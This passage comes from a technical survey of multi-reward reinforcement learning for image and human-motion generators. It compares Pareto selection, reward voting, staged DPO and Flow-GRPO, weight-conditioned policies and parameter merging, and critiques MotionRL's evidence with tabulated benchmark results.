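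After selection, the program still needs one number for each remaining sample to update the policy, and that number largely decides the balance between the rewards. For example, when the total is used as the reward, sample D has an advantage of −1.15 and the update makes it less likely. With Parrot's preference tag, D has the highest reward in the batch, 0.95, and the update promotes it the most. In both cases, Pareto selection determines only that D is kept. The choice of weights and the problem of units therefore return at this stage.

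### Learning from the worst samples as well

In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to recover the missing negative signal. They fine-tune AnyText, an image generator for signs and posters that contain readable words. It has to spell the words correctly without making the image worse. Their three rewards are text match, spelling accuracy measured by character-recognition software, and a human-preference score called HPS.

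The policy generates 16 images per prompt. POCA keeps the undominated images and those that dominate no other image. It finds the second group by negating all the scores and running the same selection again. The first group is meant to supply examples to imitate and the second to supply examples to avoid. The remaining images get an advantage of zero.

This two-way filter removes even fewer samples. It keeps all five motions, because nothing dominates A, B or D, and C, D and E dominate nothing. With 16 images and three independent rewards, it would keep about 12 on average. The ordinary combined advantage then mostly determines what the model learns, as it would in GRPO without a filter.

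POCA adds a curriculum, which starts with easy prompts and moves on to harder ones. At the start of each of three stages, the current model generates images for every prompt, and the average spelling reward of a prompt's images determines its difficulty. POCA removes a few of the easiest and hardest prompts and sorts the rest into easy, medium and hard. From the first stage to the last, the share of easy training prompts falls from 60% to 10% and the share of hard ones rises from 10% to 30%. Fan and colleagues chose spelling as the measure because it varied much more between prompts than the other two rewards.

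They also tested the parts separately. The table shows the results for English text. Sentence accuracy is the share of text lines with no spelling errors.

| Training | Sentence accuracy | Text match | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyText before fine-tuning | 0.704 | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.725 | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Undominated images only | 0.723 | 0.899 | 0.271 |
| Images that dominate nothing only | 0.727 | 0.902 | 0.271 |
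| Both sets | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| Both sets and curriculum (POCA) | 0.765 | 0.899 | 0.269 |

With the same base model, rewards and prompts, training only on undominated images, as Parrot does, did no better than using the equally weighted sum. Training only on the worst images worked at least as well as training only on the best. Using both sets raised sentence accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the weighted sum, and choosing prompts with the curriculum added another 2.7, about two-thirds of POCA's total gain. The results for Chinese text follow a similar pattern.

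POCA does not dominate the weighted sum either, since its HPS score is slightly lower. Fan and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the three rewards, which gives extra influence to the lowest one. It reached 0.740 for sentence accuracy and 0.903 for text match, about the same as the two-way selection. This suggests that a better formula can do much of what the selection does without discarding samples. However, the 22 participants in a study of 50 image sets preferred POCA to both AnyText and the weighted sum on spelling, prompt-following and looks.

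The curriculum adds a cost. Measuring the difficulty of all 20,000 prompts took about 15 hours on eight GPUs.

Other methods address samples like D that survive selection despite uneven rewards. *Flow-Multi* adds Pareto selection to Flow-GRPO, the algorithm Tencent's team used for motion, and fine-tunes a text-to-image model with four rewards. It removes dominated images, then reduces the influence of the remaining images with low rewards. It reports more balanced gains than Flow-GRPO alone.

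*GPDPO* (2026) is a method for models that generate output token by token. It normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, then sets a sample's advantage to zero if its rewards conflict, meaning that some are above average and others below. It also learns from pairs in which one sample dominates the other and at least one of them has conflicting rewards. In the example, all five motions have conflicting rewards, even B, whose preference score of 0.50 is just below the average of 0.53, so all their advantages would be zero. The method would learn only from three pairs, in which A is preferred to E, and B is preferred to both C and E. D appears in no pair, so it would have no influence. *GPDPO* still takes a weight for each reward as an input.

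### Choosing pairs from the two frontiers

Dominance is also a natural way to pick the winners and losers that DPO needs. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li et al., 2025) introduces CaPO, a method that builds these pairs without human labels. CaPO generates 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and scores them for human preference, text match and aesthetics.

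CaPO first converts each raw score $r$ into an estimated win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

$$R(x_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their win rates are about 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. Raising the top score from 2 to 10 only lifts its win rate to almost 1, so an extreme score can't overwhelm the other rewards. Win rates still depend on the scale of the scores, and scores that differ by hundredths all give win rates near 0.5. Two of the three reward models therefore needed an adjustment for the conversion to make sense.

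CaPO then takes winners from the upper Pareto frontier (images that no other image dominates) and losers from the lower one (images that dominate no other image), and removes any overlap between the two sets. A winner doesn't have to dominate the loser it is paired with. In the example, A and C could form a pair even though C has the higher quality score. CaPO averages each image's win rates over the rewards and trains the model to prefer one image over the other by the difference between their averages. The update therefore uses an equally weighted sum, even though the selection is Pareto-based.

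Lee and colleagues compared this selection with a simpler rule that adds up each sample's win rates and pairs the samples with the highest and lowest totals. They tried both rules with DPO and with CaPO's own loss. The table shows average scores for SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| Loss and pair selection | Preference | Text match | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL before fine-tuning | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
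| DPO, highest and lowest total | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 |
| DPO, Pareto frontiers | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 |
| CaPO, highest and lowest total | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| CaPO, Pareto frontiers | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Choosing pairs from the frontiers improved all three scores with both losses. This is better evidence for Pareto selection than Parrot's comparison with DPOK, because only the choice of pairs changed. But the gains are small, and the scores come from the same reward models used to choose the pairs. On a second base model, SD3-medium, DPO's text-match score was slightly lower with pairs chosen from the frontiers than with pairs chosen by totals (0.909 against 0.910).

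GenEval, which was not among the rewards, tests whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the image. CaPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-medium's from 0.68 to 0.71. SDXL improved most at counting objects, from 0.39 to 0.48, and didn't improve at positioning them.

CaPO takes all of its pairs from the original model, so its frontiers never include samples from the improved model. It also has to generate and score 1.6 million images before training starts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), which instead moves whole batches towards a Pareto front, criticises Parrot, CaPO and similar methods for needing extra modules or extensive relabelling.

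### Letting the rewards vote

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) replaces dominance with a majority vote. It takes image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices, and ignores the human labels. The pairs are instead judged by four scoring models, which are HPS, CLIP (text match), PickScore (human preference) and an aesthetics scorer. Each model votes for one image, and DPO treats the image with more votes as the winner.

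Voting doesn't depend on units, and unlike dominance, it picks a winner in most pairs. With the three rewards in the motion example, D now loses to every other motion by two votes to one, despite its high preference score. But voting ignores margins, so two improvements of 0.01 outweigh a loss of 0.5. With four rewards, the vote can also tie, in which case the formula gives a label of zero and the pair has no effect on training.

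Tamboli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted how often each fine-tuned version beat the original model on each score. Unlike ordinary DPO, their method also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps. All figures are percentages. DiffusionDPO is DPO for diffusion models, trained on human choices.

| Training labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
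|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (DiffusionDPO) | 70.7 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.9 |
| HPS alone | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Majority vote, fixed reference model | 63.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |

Training on HPS alone severely lowered the aesthetics score, and training on the sum of raw scores made the text match worse than in the original model. Training with the majority vote improved all four scores. On SDXL the results were less even, with a win rate of 98% on HPS but 44% on aesthetics for the same prompts.

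These win rates are biased towards the vote over DiffusionDPO, because the four models that score the images also labelled the training pairs. Much of the gain depends on updating the reference model. With a fixed reference, the vote did worse than DiffusionDPO on HPS and PickScore. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from the original model than ordinary DPO would allow, so it can raise the four scores more without necessarily producing images that people prefer.

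## What did MotionRL achieve with three rewards?

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues applied Pareto selection to human motion. Their system, MotionRL, fine-tunes a text-to-motion generator for text adherence, motion quality and human preference at once. It beat the model it started from on R-Precision and FID, and its preference reward raised a learned preference score. However, the three rewards hardly conflicted in its tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method balances conflicting rewards.

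### A starting model with two rewards

MotionRL builds on InstructMotion, an earlier model from the same research group. In *Learning Generalizable Human Motion Generator with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to fine-tune Zhang and colleagues' token-by-token generator. They wanted it to handle new combinations of familiar actions, which generators trained on HumanML3D often get wrong. They used a language model to split the dataset's captions into simple actions and join these into new prompts, such as "a person walks forward and flexes their left arm", and people then removed the implausible ones.

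The new prompts have no recordings, so the only reward available for them is the closeness of the motion's embedding to the text's. For prompts from HumanML3D, Mao and colleagues added a second reward for closeness to the recording. They combined the two in a weighted sum and tested several weights on HumanML3D:

| Weight on text | Weight on recording | Top-1 R-Precision | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
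| Before fine-tuning | – | 0.491 | 0.116 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.514 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.499 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.502 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.503 | 0.104 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.505 | 0.099 |

In MotionRL, the rewards did conflict. Using the text reward alone gave the best R-Precision but made FID worse than before fine-tuning. Some of that damage may have come from the reward's weight, which was five times as large as in the best combination. At lower weights, increasing the text reward's weight improved both scores, so text adherence and motion quality seem to conflict only when the text reward is weighted heavily.

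On new prompts, though, human evaluators rated the version trained on the text reward alone above the version trained on both rewards, the reverse of the FID ranking. When a prompt is unfamiliar, people may care more about whether the action is right than how close the motion is to the recordings. It's also possible that the damage FID measured on HumanML3D was too small for people to notice.

### How MotionRL trains

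MotionRL makes three copies of each prompt, one for each reward, and adds a tag to each copy that names its reward. The policy generates a batch of motions for each copy, and the program scores them on all three rewards and drops the dominated ones, as Parrot does with images. PPO then updates the generator on the remaining motions. With slightly simplified notation, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{1}{|\mathcal P_k|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal P_k}\left[r(t_k,m)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m\mid t_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid t_k)}\right]$$

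where $t_k$ is the prompt with tag $k$ and $\mathcal P_k$ is the set of undominated motions for it. Dividing by the size of that set keeps a tag from gaining influence just because more of its motions survived. If four survive, each counts for a quarter, and if ten survive, each counts for a tenth.

Each motion seems to be rewarded only for the goal in its tag, as in Parrot. According to the appendix, the tag marks which reward the program calculates for that sample, and the method doesn't need to sum the rewards. But MotionRL isn't entirely clear on this, because it also describes $r$ as a reward that takes all three goals into account.

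Pareto selection needs a varied batch because it can't usefully choose between motions that are all alike. Liu and colleagues found that greedy sampling, which favours the most likely codes, gave the generator too little variety to learn from and caused the critic to overfit. They instead sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely codes more likely. For example, it changes the probabilities of two codes from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.81 and 0.19.

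MotionRL also needs a small network to convert joint positions into the rotations that MotionCritic takes as input. The usual method fits SMPL, a standard digital body model, to each sequence in more than 20 rounds of adjustment, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the network to imitate the results of this fitting on HumanML3D. Convolutional layers capture how the joints relate to each other, and a recurrent network, which processes frames in order, captures how the pose changes over time. The authors call the network's conversion accurate, but they show only an example and no error figures, so it is hard to know how much noise it adds to the preference reward.

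### Normalisation as a hidden weight

MotionRL brings the rewards to a similar scale with min-max normalisation:

$$r_{\text{norm}}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are rough estimates of the lowest and highest scores for that reward. If text scores run from −10 to 0, a score of −2 becomes 0.8. The paper gives separate formulas for scores outside the estimated range, but they simplify to this one, so those scores are not clipped. For example, a score of −12 becomes −0.2.

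Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage over weighted sums, because the estimates can be rough and nobody has to fine-tune weights. That is true of the selection step, which doesn't depend on units, but not of the update, where dividing a reward by its estimated range has the same effect as giving it a fixed weight. If someone estimates a range of 20 instead of 10, every difference in that reward is halved, and the reward has less influence relative to the KL penalty and the other two rewards.

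Unlike GDPO, MotionRL keeps these ranges fixed, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences when all the motions for a prompt score alike.

### Why the tags needed blending

The tags caused a problem at first. The pretrained generator had never seen them, and its performance dropped noticeably when Liu and colleagues added them to the prompts. They attribute this to the small size of motion datasets, which leaves the generator sensitive to small changes in the text. Their solution was to mix the features of the tagged prompt with those of the plain one:

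$$\hat f_{t_k}=(1-\alpha)\,f_t+\alpha\,f_{t_k}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, for example, nine-tenths of the mixture comes from the plain prompt, which the generator already handles well.

Blending also weakens the effect of the tags. The plain part is the same for every tag, so blending multiplies the difference between two tagged versions of a prompt by $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the generator receives a tenth of the original difference between "improve text adherence" and "improve motion quality". A small $\alpha$ therefore protects the pretrained model but makes the balance harder to control with tags. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may have limited control over the output, but they don't report which $\alpha$ they used or how the results depend on it.

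### Results on HumanML3D

The table compares MotionRL with its two predecessors and with MoMask, a 2023 generator that learns to fill in hidden parts of a motion. Lower is better for FID and the text–motion distance.

| Motions from | Top-1 R-Precision | FID | Text–motion distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.511 | 0.002 | 2.974 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.491 | 0.116 | 3.118 |
| InstructMotion | 0.505 | 0.099 | 3.028 |
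| MotionRL | 0.531 | 0.066 | 2.898 |
| MoMask, given the true length | 0.521 | 0.045 | 2.958 |

MotionRL improved on InstructMotion on all three measures, and FID fell by a third. MoMask still had a better FID, but it is given the length of the real recording, while MotionRL has to determine when to stop. Liu and colleagues argue that being given the length improves FID without improving the motion. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that MotionRL would outperform MoMask if neither model were given the length.

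A bigger problem is that MotionRL was trained on nearly the same measures used to evaluate it in the table. R-Precision, FID and the text–motion distance are all computed with the encoders of Guo and colleagues, which also supply part of MotionRL's text and quality rewards. The test prompts were not in the training data, so the model did learn something general. But it may have learned to score well with these encoders better than it learned to follow prompts. Its motions lie closer to their prompts than real recordings do, which fits that explanation.

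MotionRL also scored higher than the other models on MotionCritic, but MotionCritic was one of its rewards too. The user study is more independent evidence, and Liu and colleagues report that volunteers favoured MotionRL's motions. However, the study was small, and volunteers gave a single overall verdict on text match, quality and smoothness, so it can't show whether all three improved.

### The rewards hardly conflicted

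The paper's most informative test compares versions of the model trained with different combinations of rewards. The perception column shows MotionCritic's score, where higher is better.

| Rewards used | Top-1 R-Precision | FID | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.519 | 0.090 | 0.495 |
| Quality and text | 0.528 | 0.064 | 0.465 |
| All three | 0.531 | 0.064 | 0.494 |

(The paper gives the full model's FID as 0.064 here and 0.066 in its main comparison.)

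If the rewards had competed, the model with all three should have lost some preference score in exchange for better text adherence and quality, but it lost only 0.001. Adding the preference reward to the other two didn't hurt either metric, since FID stayed the same and R-Precision rose by 0.003. That rise is about as large as the margin of error that Mao and colleagues report for InstructMotion's R-Precision, so it may be noise. The full model comes close to the best result in every column, but a plain weighted sum might have done just as well, and Liu and colleagues don't report one for comparison.

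The preference-only run raised Top-1 R-Precision from InstructMotion's 0.505 to 0.519 and lowered FID from 0.099 to 0.090, which is surprising because its only reward, MotionCritic, has no information about the prompt. The run didn't use the encoders of Guo and colleagues as a reward, so it can't have improved by exploiting them. Perhaps motions with fewer defects are easier for the encoders to recognise. But the paper also describes an extra loss that pulls generated motions towards their captions during ordinary training, and that loss may account for some of the gain. A run with the extra loss and no rewards would show how much.

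In Liu and colleagues' own test, training on human perception improved the other scores. That result also weakens part of the case for using several rewards, because they had added the text and quality rewards partly out of fear that such training would damage those scores.

One possible reason the rewards didn't conflict is that training raised the preference score only slightly. Adding the preference reward to the other two raised it by 0.029. If this is a raw MotionCritic score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the new motion to the old one about 50.7% of the time. If the score is normalised, the raw difference is larger. With an estimated range of 10, for example, it would be 0.29, and people would prefer the new motion about 57% of the time. By comparison, fine-tuning in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* raised the average score by more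 than four points before the motions became noticeably less recognisable. That work used a different generator and training method, but it suggests that conflicts may appear only when training pushes the preference score much harder than MotionRL did.

In *ReAlign*, Weng, Tan and colleagues also found little conflict between a text reward and a reward for closeness to recorded motion. They use the rewards to steer each denoising step of a diffusion model instead of fine-tuning the generator. For MLD, adding the second reward to the text reward improved motion quality (FID fell from 0.212 to 0.195) and barely reduced text match (Top-1 R-Precision fell from 0.568 to 0.567).

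### Where the improvement came from

MotionRL achieved most of its gain on the standard scores without its new preference reward. With only the text and quality rewards, it reached a Top-1 R-Precision of 0.528, which accounts for 0.023 of its 0.026 improvement over InstructMotion. It also achieved the full improvement in FID. InstructMotion had used the same two kinds of reward, so something else must explain the difference. Possible explanations include the second pair of encoders, the tags, the Pareto selection and another 40,000 iterations of training, but the published runs don't separate their effects.

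Liu and colleagues compared training with and without Pareto selection, but they show the result only as a plot of reward values. They report that selection raised the rewards overall. They give no R-Precision, FID or human ratings for the version without it, and the rewards come from the same networks that guided the training. Fan and colleagues found that, for images, training only on undominated samples did no better than using an equally weighted sum of the rewards. MotionRL's plot isn't strong enough evidence to conclude that motion is different.

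A few more runs would settle much of this. One would train on a weighted sum of all three rewards, leaving everything else unchanged. Another would use only the text reward, since Mao and colleagues found a conflict there. If MotionRL's selection method preserved FID while a weighted sum with the same R-Precision did not, that would be good evidence for the selection method.

Liu and colleagues name a different limitation: MotionRL depends heavily on the quality of its perception model. They say improving on the human-preference goal would require more human judgments.

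### How MotionRL looks next to other work

MotionRL was new in combining a human-preference reward with its other two rewards and using Pareto selection to balance them. Liu and colleagues also call it the first multi-reward reinforcement learning method for text-to-motion generation and the first attempt to use reinforcement learning to improve how people perceive the generated motions. Both claims are too broad, because InstructMotion had already combined two rewards, and Sheng and colleagues had already fine-tuned MotionGPT with a reward learned from human preferences.

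(The name InstructMotion can cause confusion here. Han and colleagues use it for an earlier work based on human preferences, apparently the one by Sheng and colleagues and not the model that MotionRL started from.)

Later papers describe MotionRL in different ways. *MoRL* (2026) credits it with introducing multi-reward optimisation to match human preferences better, which is close to the MotionRL paper's own description. Weng and colleagues list it among methods that improve preferences or motion quality without explicitly addressing the mismatch between text and motion. This seems inconsistent with MotionRL's text reward and higher R-Precision. Tan and colleagues write that earlier fine-tuning methods for motion typically focus on a single aspect, but they don't cite MotionRL. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-level Causal LLM-based Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Alignment*,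 still name a lack of alignment with human preferences as a weakness of motion generators based on language models.

Pareto selection has not become standard in text-to-motion generation either. Tan and colleagues use a weighted sum with fixed weights, and in *Open-UniMo* Wang and colleagues simply add their rewards. Complexity may be one reason. MotionRL needs three tagged copies of every prompt, a critic and a conversion network, and *Motion-R1* describes reinforcement learning methods for motion in general as often too complex to scale or adapt.

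Newer generators have also scored better than MotionRL. MLD++, a later version of MLD, has a Top-1 R-Precision of 0.548 and an FID of 0.073 before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning with the fixed weighted sum of Tan and colleagues improves these scores to 0.603 and 0.052. Chen, Do and Kim's diffusion model does better still on both without any reinforcement learning. These comparisons show that the choice of generator can affect the scores as much as MotionRL's fine-tuning did. They don't show that a weighted sum is better than Pareto selection, because the generators are different.

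## Can the balance be set in stages or changed after training?

A weighted sum fixes the balance between rewards before training starts, so anyone who later wants to trade some text adherence for smoother movement has to train again. MotionRL's tags offer a little control after training, but blending weakens them. One alternative is to spread the rewards over successive training stages. The balance can also be left open until after training. A model can take the weights as an input, a user can average the parameters of several fine-tuned copies, or a reward can steer each motion while the generator produces it.

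### Human preference first, measurable faults second

Tencent's billion-parameter flow-matching generator, *HY-Motion 1.0*, goes through two stages of reinforcement learning after its ordinary training. The first uses DPO on the 9,228 human-judged pairs, and the second uses Flow-GRPO with the text reward and the penalties for foot sliding and root drift.

Tencent's team starts with human choices because nobody can write a formula for whether a motion looks right and fits a complicated prompt. They describe DPO as a "semantic anchor" that makes physically possible motions less likely if they don't do what the user asked. But DPO is poor at enforcing strict limits, because a preference pair records which clip is better, not how far a foot may slide. The second stage therefore uses explicit scores for faults that a program can measure.

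Running DPO before Flow-GRPO also keeps the human judgements relevant, because annotators compared motions from the model just before DPO. If Flow-GRPO had come first, the policy would no longer have tended to produce those motions, and the team might have needed new judgements. Flow-GRPO's rewards are easier to keep current because programs compute them and can score whatever the policy produces at the time.

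The risk is that the second stage undoes the first, since its reward contains no human-preference score. How much survives depends on the reference model in the KL penalty. Suppose DPO reaches its ideal policy, $\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_{\text{pref}}/\beta_1}$, where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the hidden preference reward that DPO fits. If the second stage uses $\pi_1$ as its reference model, its own ideal policy is

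$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{pref}}}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right)$$

A weighted sum with weights $1/\beta_1$ and $1/\beta_2$ would give the same policy, so the order of the stages makes no difference in the ideal case. For example, suppose two motions are equally likely at first, but the first has a preference reward that is 1 higher and the second has a second-stage reward that is 1 higher. With $\beta_1=0.5$, DPO makes the first motion 7.4 times as likely as the second. With $\beta_2=0.25$, Flow-GRPO then multiplies the odds of the second motion by 55, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as the first.

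If the reference model in the second stage is instead the generator from before DPO, the preference term disappears and the ideal policy doesn't depend on the first stage. *HY-Motion 1.0* uses the same symbol for the reference model in both stages and doesn't specify whether the model changes between them. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, so some of the first stage's effect probably remains either way.

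Rewards that a program can compute don't need separate stages. *OmniMoGen* (2025) uses GRPO to increase a weighted sum of two such rewards, one for similarity to a target motion and one that penalises foot sliding. Tencent's team also combines its text and physics rewards in a single stage. The team uses a separate stage only for human judgements, because DPO learns from preference pairs and doesn't produce a score that could be added to the sum.

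To test the finished model, the team wrote over 2,000 prompts and had people rate the motions from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Instruction-following | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| HY-Motion 1.0 | 3.24 | 3.43 |
| DART | 2.31 | 3.11 |
| MoMask | 2.31 | 2.79 |
| GoToZero | 2.19 | 2.86 |
| LoM | 2.17 | 3.06 |

HY-Motion 1.0 was rated highest for both instruction-following and quality in all six categories of motion, from walking to game-character actions, with a much larger lead in instruction-following. But it also has more parameters and far more training data than most rivals, and a separate language model rewrites the user's prompt. The team calls the whole sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning essential, yet it published no comparison with and without DPO or Flow-GRPO. The ratings therefore can't show how much either stage helped, or whether Flow-GRPO reversed some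 of DPO's gains. Rating motions generated from the same prompts after each stage would answer both questions.

### One model that takes the weights as input

A model can learn many balances at once if it receives the reward weights as an input. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, Disney Research, SIGGRAPH 2025) did this for a motion tracker.

A motion tracker takes a finished motion and works out how to drive the joints of a simulated body or a real robot to follow it, whereas a text-to-motion generator produces the motion itself, usually without simulating forces. *PhysMoDPO* (2026) runs the generated motion through a tracker, and its rewards score the result on text match, foot sliding and closeness to the generated motion.

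A tracker's rewards conflict because a body often can't follow a recording exactly. Transferring human movement to a robot's body introduces sliding feet and poses that would make it fall, and following a fast dance too closely makes the joints jitter. Six of AMOR's seven rewards measure how well the body matches the recording (upper body, lower body, feet, hands-and-feet poses, overall orientation, and velocity), and the seventh measures smoothness.

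At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random set of weights that add up to 1 and gives it to the policy. The critic estimates each reward separately, which yields seven advantages, and PPO updates the policy with their weighted sum:

$$A=\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_kA_k$$

Because the weights keep changing during training, the policy has to learn to move under any combination of them. After training, a user can change the weights and see the new behaviour at once.

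Alegre and colleagues tried 8,192 random sets of weights on standing, walking and dancing, and found that no outcome dominated another. Having seven rewards partly explains this, but if the rewards were independent, only about 1,460 of the outcomes would be undominated on average. So the weights seem to trade one reward for another. The test compares the policy only with itself, so it doesn't show how good the outcomes are. Ordinary PPO with fixed, equal weights learned faster and had reached a higher total reward when the comparison ended, though Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap.

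Tests on a two-legged robot show why someone might accept that loss. With equal weights, the real robot jittered much more than the simulated one during a dance. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter without retraining. For a double pirouette, the team had to change the weights during the move, using a high velocity weight at the start to build up the spin and a higher smoothness weight towards the end. Finding these weights took about a day of trials on the robot, while training the policy had taken about five days. With fixed weights, each new combination would have required another training run.

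AMOR also trains a second, smaller policy to choose the weights from moment to moment. Its reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish simulated motion from recordings. Over 80,000 simulated episodes, the average joint error fell by about 5%, from 10.02 degrees for AMOR with equal weights to 9.55. The adjusted weights may not improve on a policy trained with PPO for equal weights alone.

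Text-to-motion generation would be harder to control this way. A tracker receives rewards throughout the motion, so the reward weights can change halfway through a pirouette, whereas a text-match score normally covers the whole clip. A simulator also measures joint angles exactly, while text match and human preference are estimated by trained networks.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) applies the same idea to flow-matching image and video models, which are closer to current motion generators. For each prompt, the program draws random reward weights, and the model takes them as an input when it generates a group of images. The program normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, then computes a separate loss for each reward and sums the losses using the drawn weights. The new layers that feed the reward weights into the network have almost no effect at first, so they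 don't disturb the pretrained model the way MotionRL's tags did.

The results include sliders between photorealism and sketch, between preserving a source image and following an editing instruction, and between animation and photorealism in video. Golan and colleagues report that their single model matches or beats models trained separately for fixed balances, so they did not find the performance loss seen with AMOR. One possible reason is that they fine-tuned a capable model for a few rewards, while AMOR learned movement from scratch with seven rewards. Sketches and photographs are also easy to tell apart, whereas a slider between text adherence and motion quality would have to control subtler differences.

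### Averaging fine-tuned copies

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained model for each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$. If a parameter is 2.0 in the text-adherence copy and 3.0 in the motion-quality copy, it is 2.3 in the merged model with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Changing the shares requires no further training, and the merged model runs as fast as a single copy.

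It isn't obvious that this should work, since a network's output doesn't depend linearly on its parameters. The method relies on a condition called linear mode connectivity, which has to hold for every reward $R_k$:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_iR_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is the average reward from picking one of the copies at random for each prompt, with probabilities $\lambda_i$. The merged model must therefore do at least as well on every reward as this random selection. If one copy scores 0.9 for text and 0.4 for quality, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.8, an even merge must score at least 0.75 for text and 0.6 for quality. Merging can also make each clip a compromise between the copies, whereas random selection uses only one copy for each clip.

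The copies have to start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it. For small changes, averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the copies' predictions. Merging usually fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues' proof that merging is close to optimal covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards, so merging needs to be tested with real rewards.

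In their own tests on two summarisation tasks with a language model, merging two copies gave about the same range of trade-offs as many separate training runs with different weighted sums. On a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic rewards, merging did better than training on weighted sums. Giving the second copy a share of 0.1 or 0.2 even improved the score on the first copy's own reward. They also trained a simulated humanoid to run, with one copy rewarded only for speed and the other also penalised for large actions. Merging beat the lottery there too, but a policy trained directly on the average of the two rewards did slightly better.

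Later tests on image generators are less favourable. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for text match and another for aesthetics. The table shows average rewards with equal weights on 1,000 test prompts. The lottery row is the average of the two copies' scores.

| Method | Text match | Aesthetics | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
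| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Lottery between the copies | 0.11 | 0.15 | – |
| Merged parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | 5.46 |
| Both copies at every denoising step | 0.27 | 0.21 | 11.11 |
| One copy, drawn at random for each step | 0.31 | 0.14 | 5.64 |
| Model trained on the weighted sum | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.46 |

The merged model did worse than the lottery on both rewards, so the condition failed, as it did at the two other balances in the table. However, running both copies at each denoising step and mixing their predictions gave the same total reward as training on the weighted sum. Drawing one copy at random for each step did nearly as well with about half the computation. With two rewards, the average gain from mixing predictions was 3.3 times the gain from merging, and with four rewards it was 8.2 times. Cheng and colleagues trained on only 25 prompts in this experiment, which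 may have pushed the copies too far apart to merge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *MapReduce LoRA* that merging works much better in several rounds. They briefly train a copy for each reward, average the copies, and start the next round from the result, so the copies never drift far apart. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used rewards for GenEval, human preference (PickScore) and rendering written words correctly. The lottery row again averages the separate copies.

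| Method | GenEval | PickScore | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.601 |
| The copy trained for that reward | 0.93 | 23.36 | 0.934 |
| Lottery between the copies | 0.79 | 22.34 | 0.768 |
| One merge | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.805 |
| Four rounds of merging | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.923 |
| Joint training on mixed prompts | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.942 |

A single merge was about as good as the lottery, while four rounds came close to the specialised copies on two of the three rewards. Joint training did slightly better on those two but gained much less on human preference. On HunyuanVideo, a video generator, three rounds scored 4.81 for visual quality and 1.81 for motion quality, beating the copies trained for each reward alone, which scored 4.37 and 1.66. Repeated merging gives up some flexibility, because a user can still change the shares in the last round but not in the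 earlier rounds, which are already part of the model.

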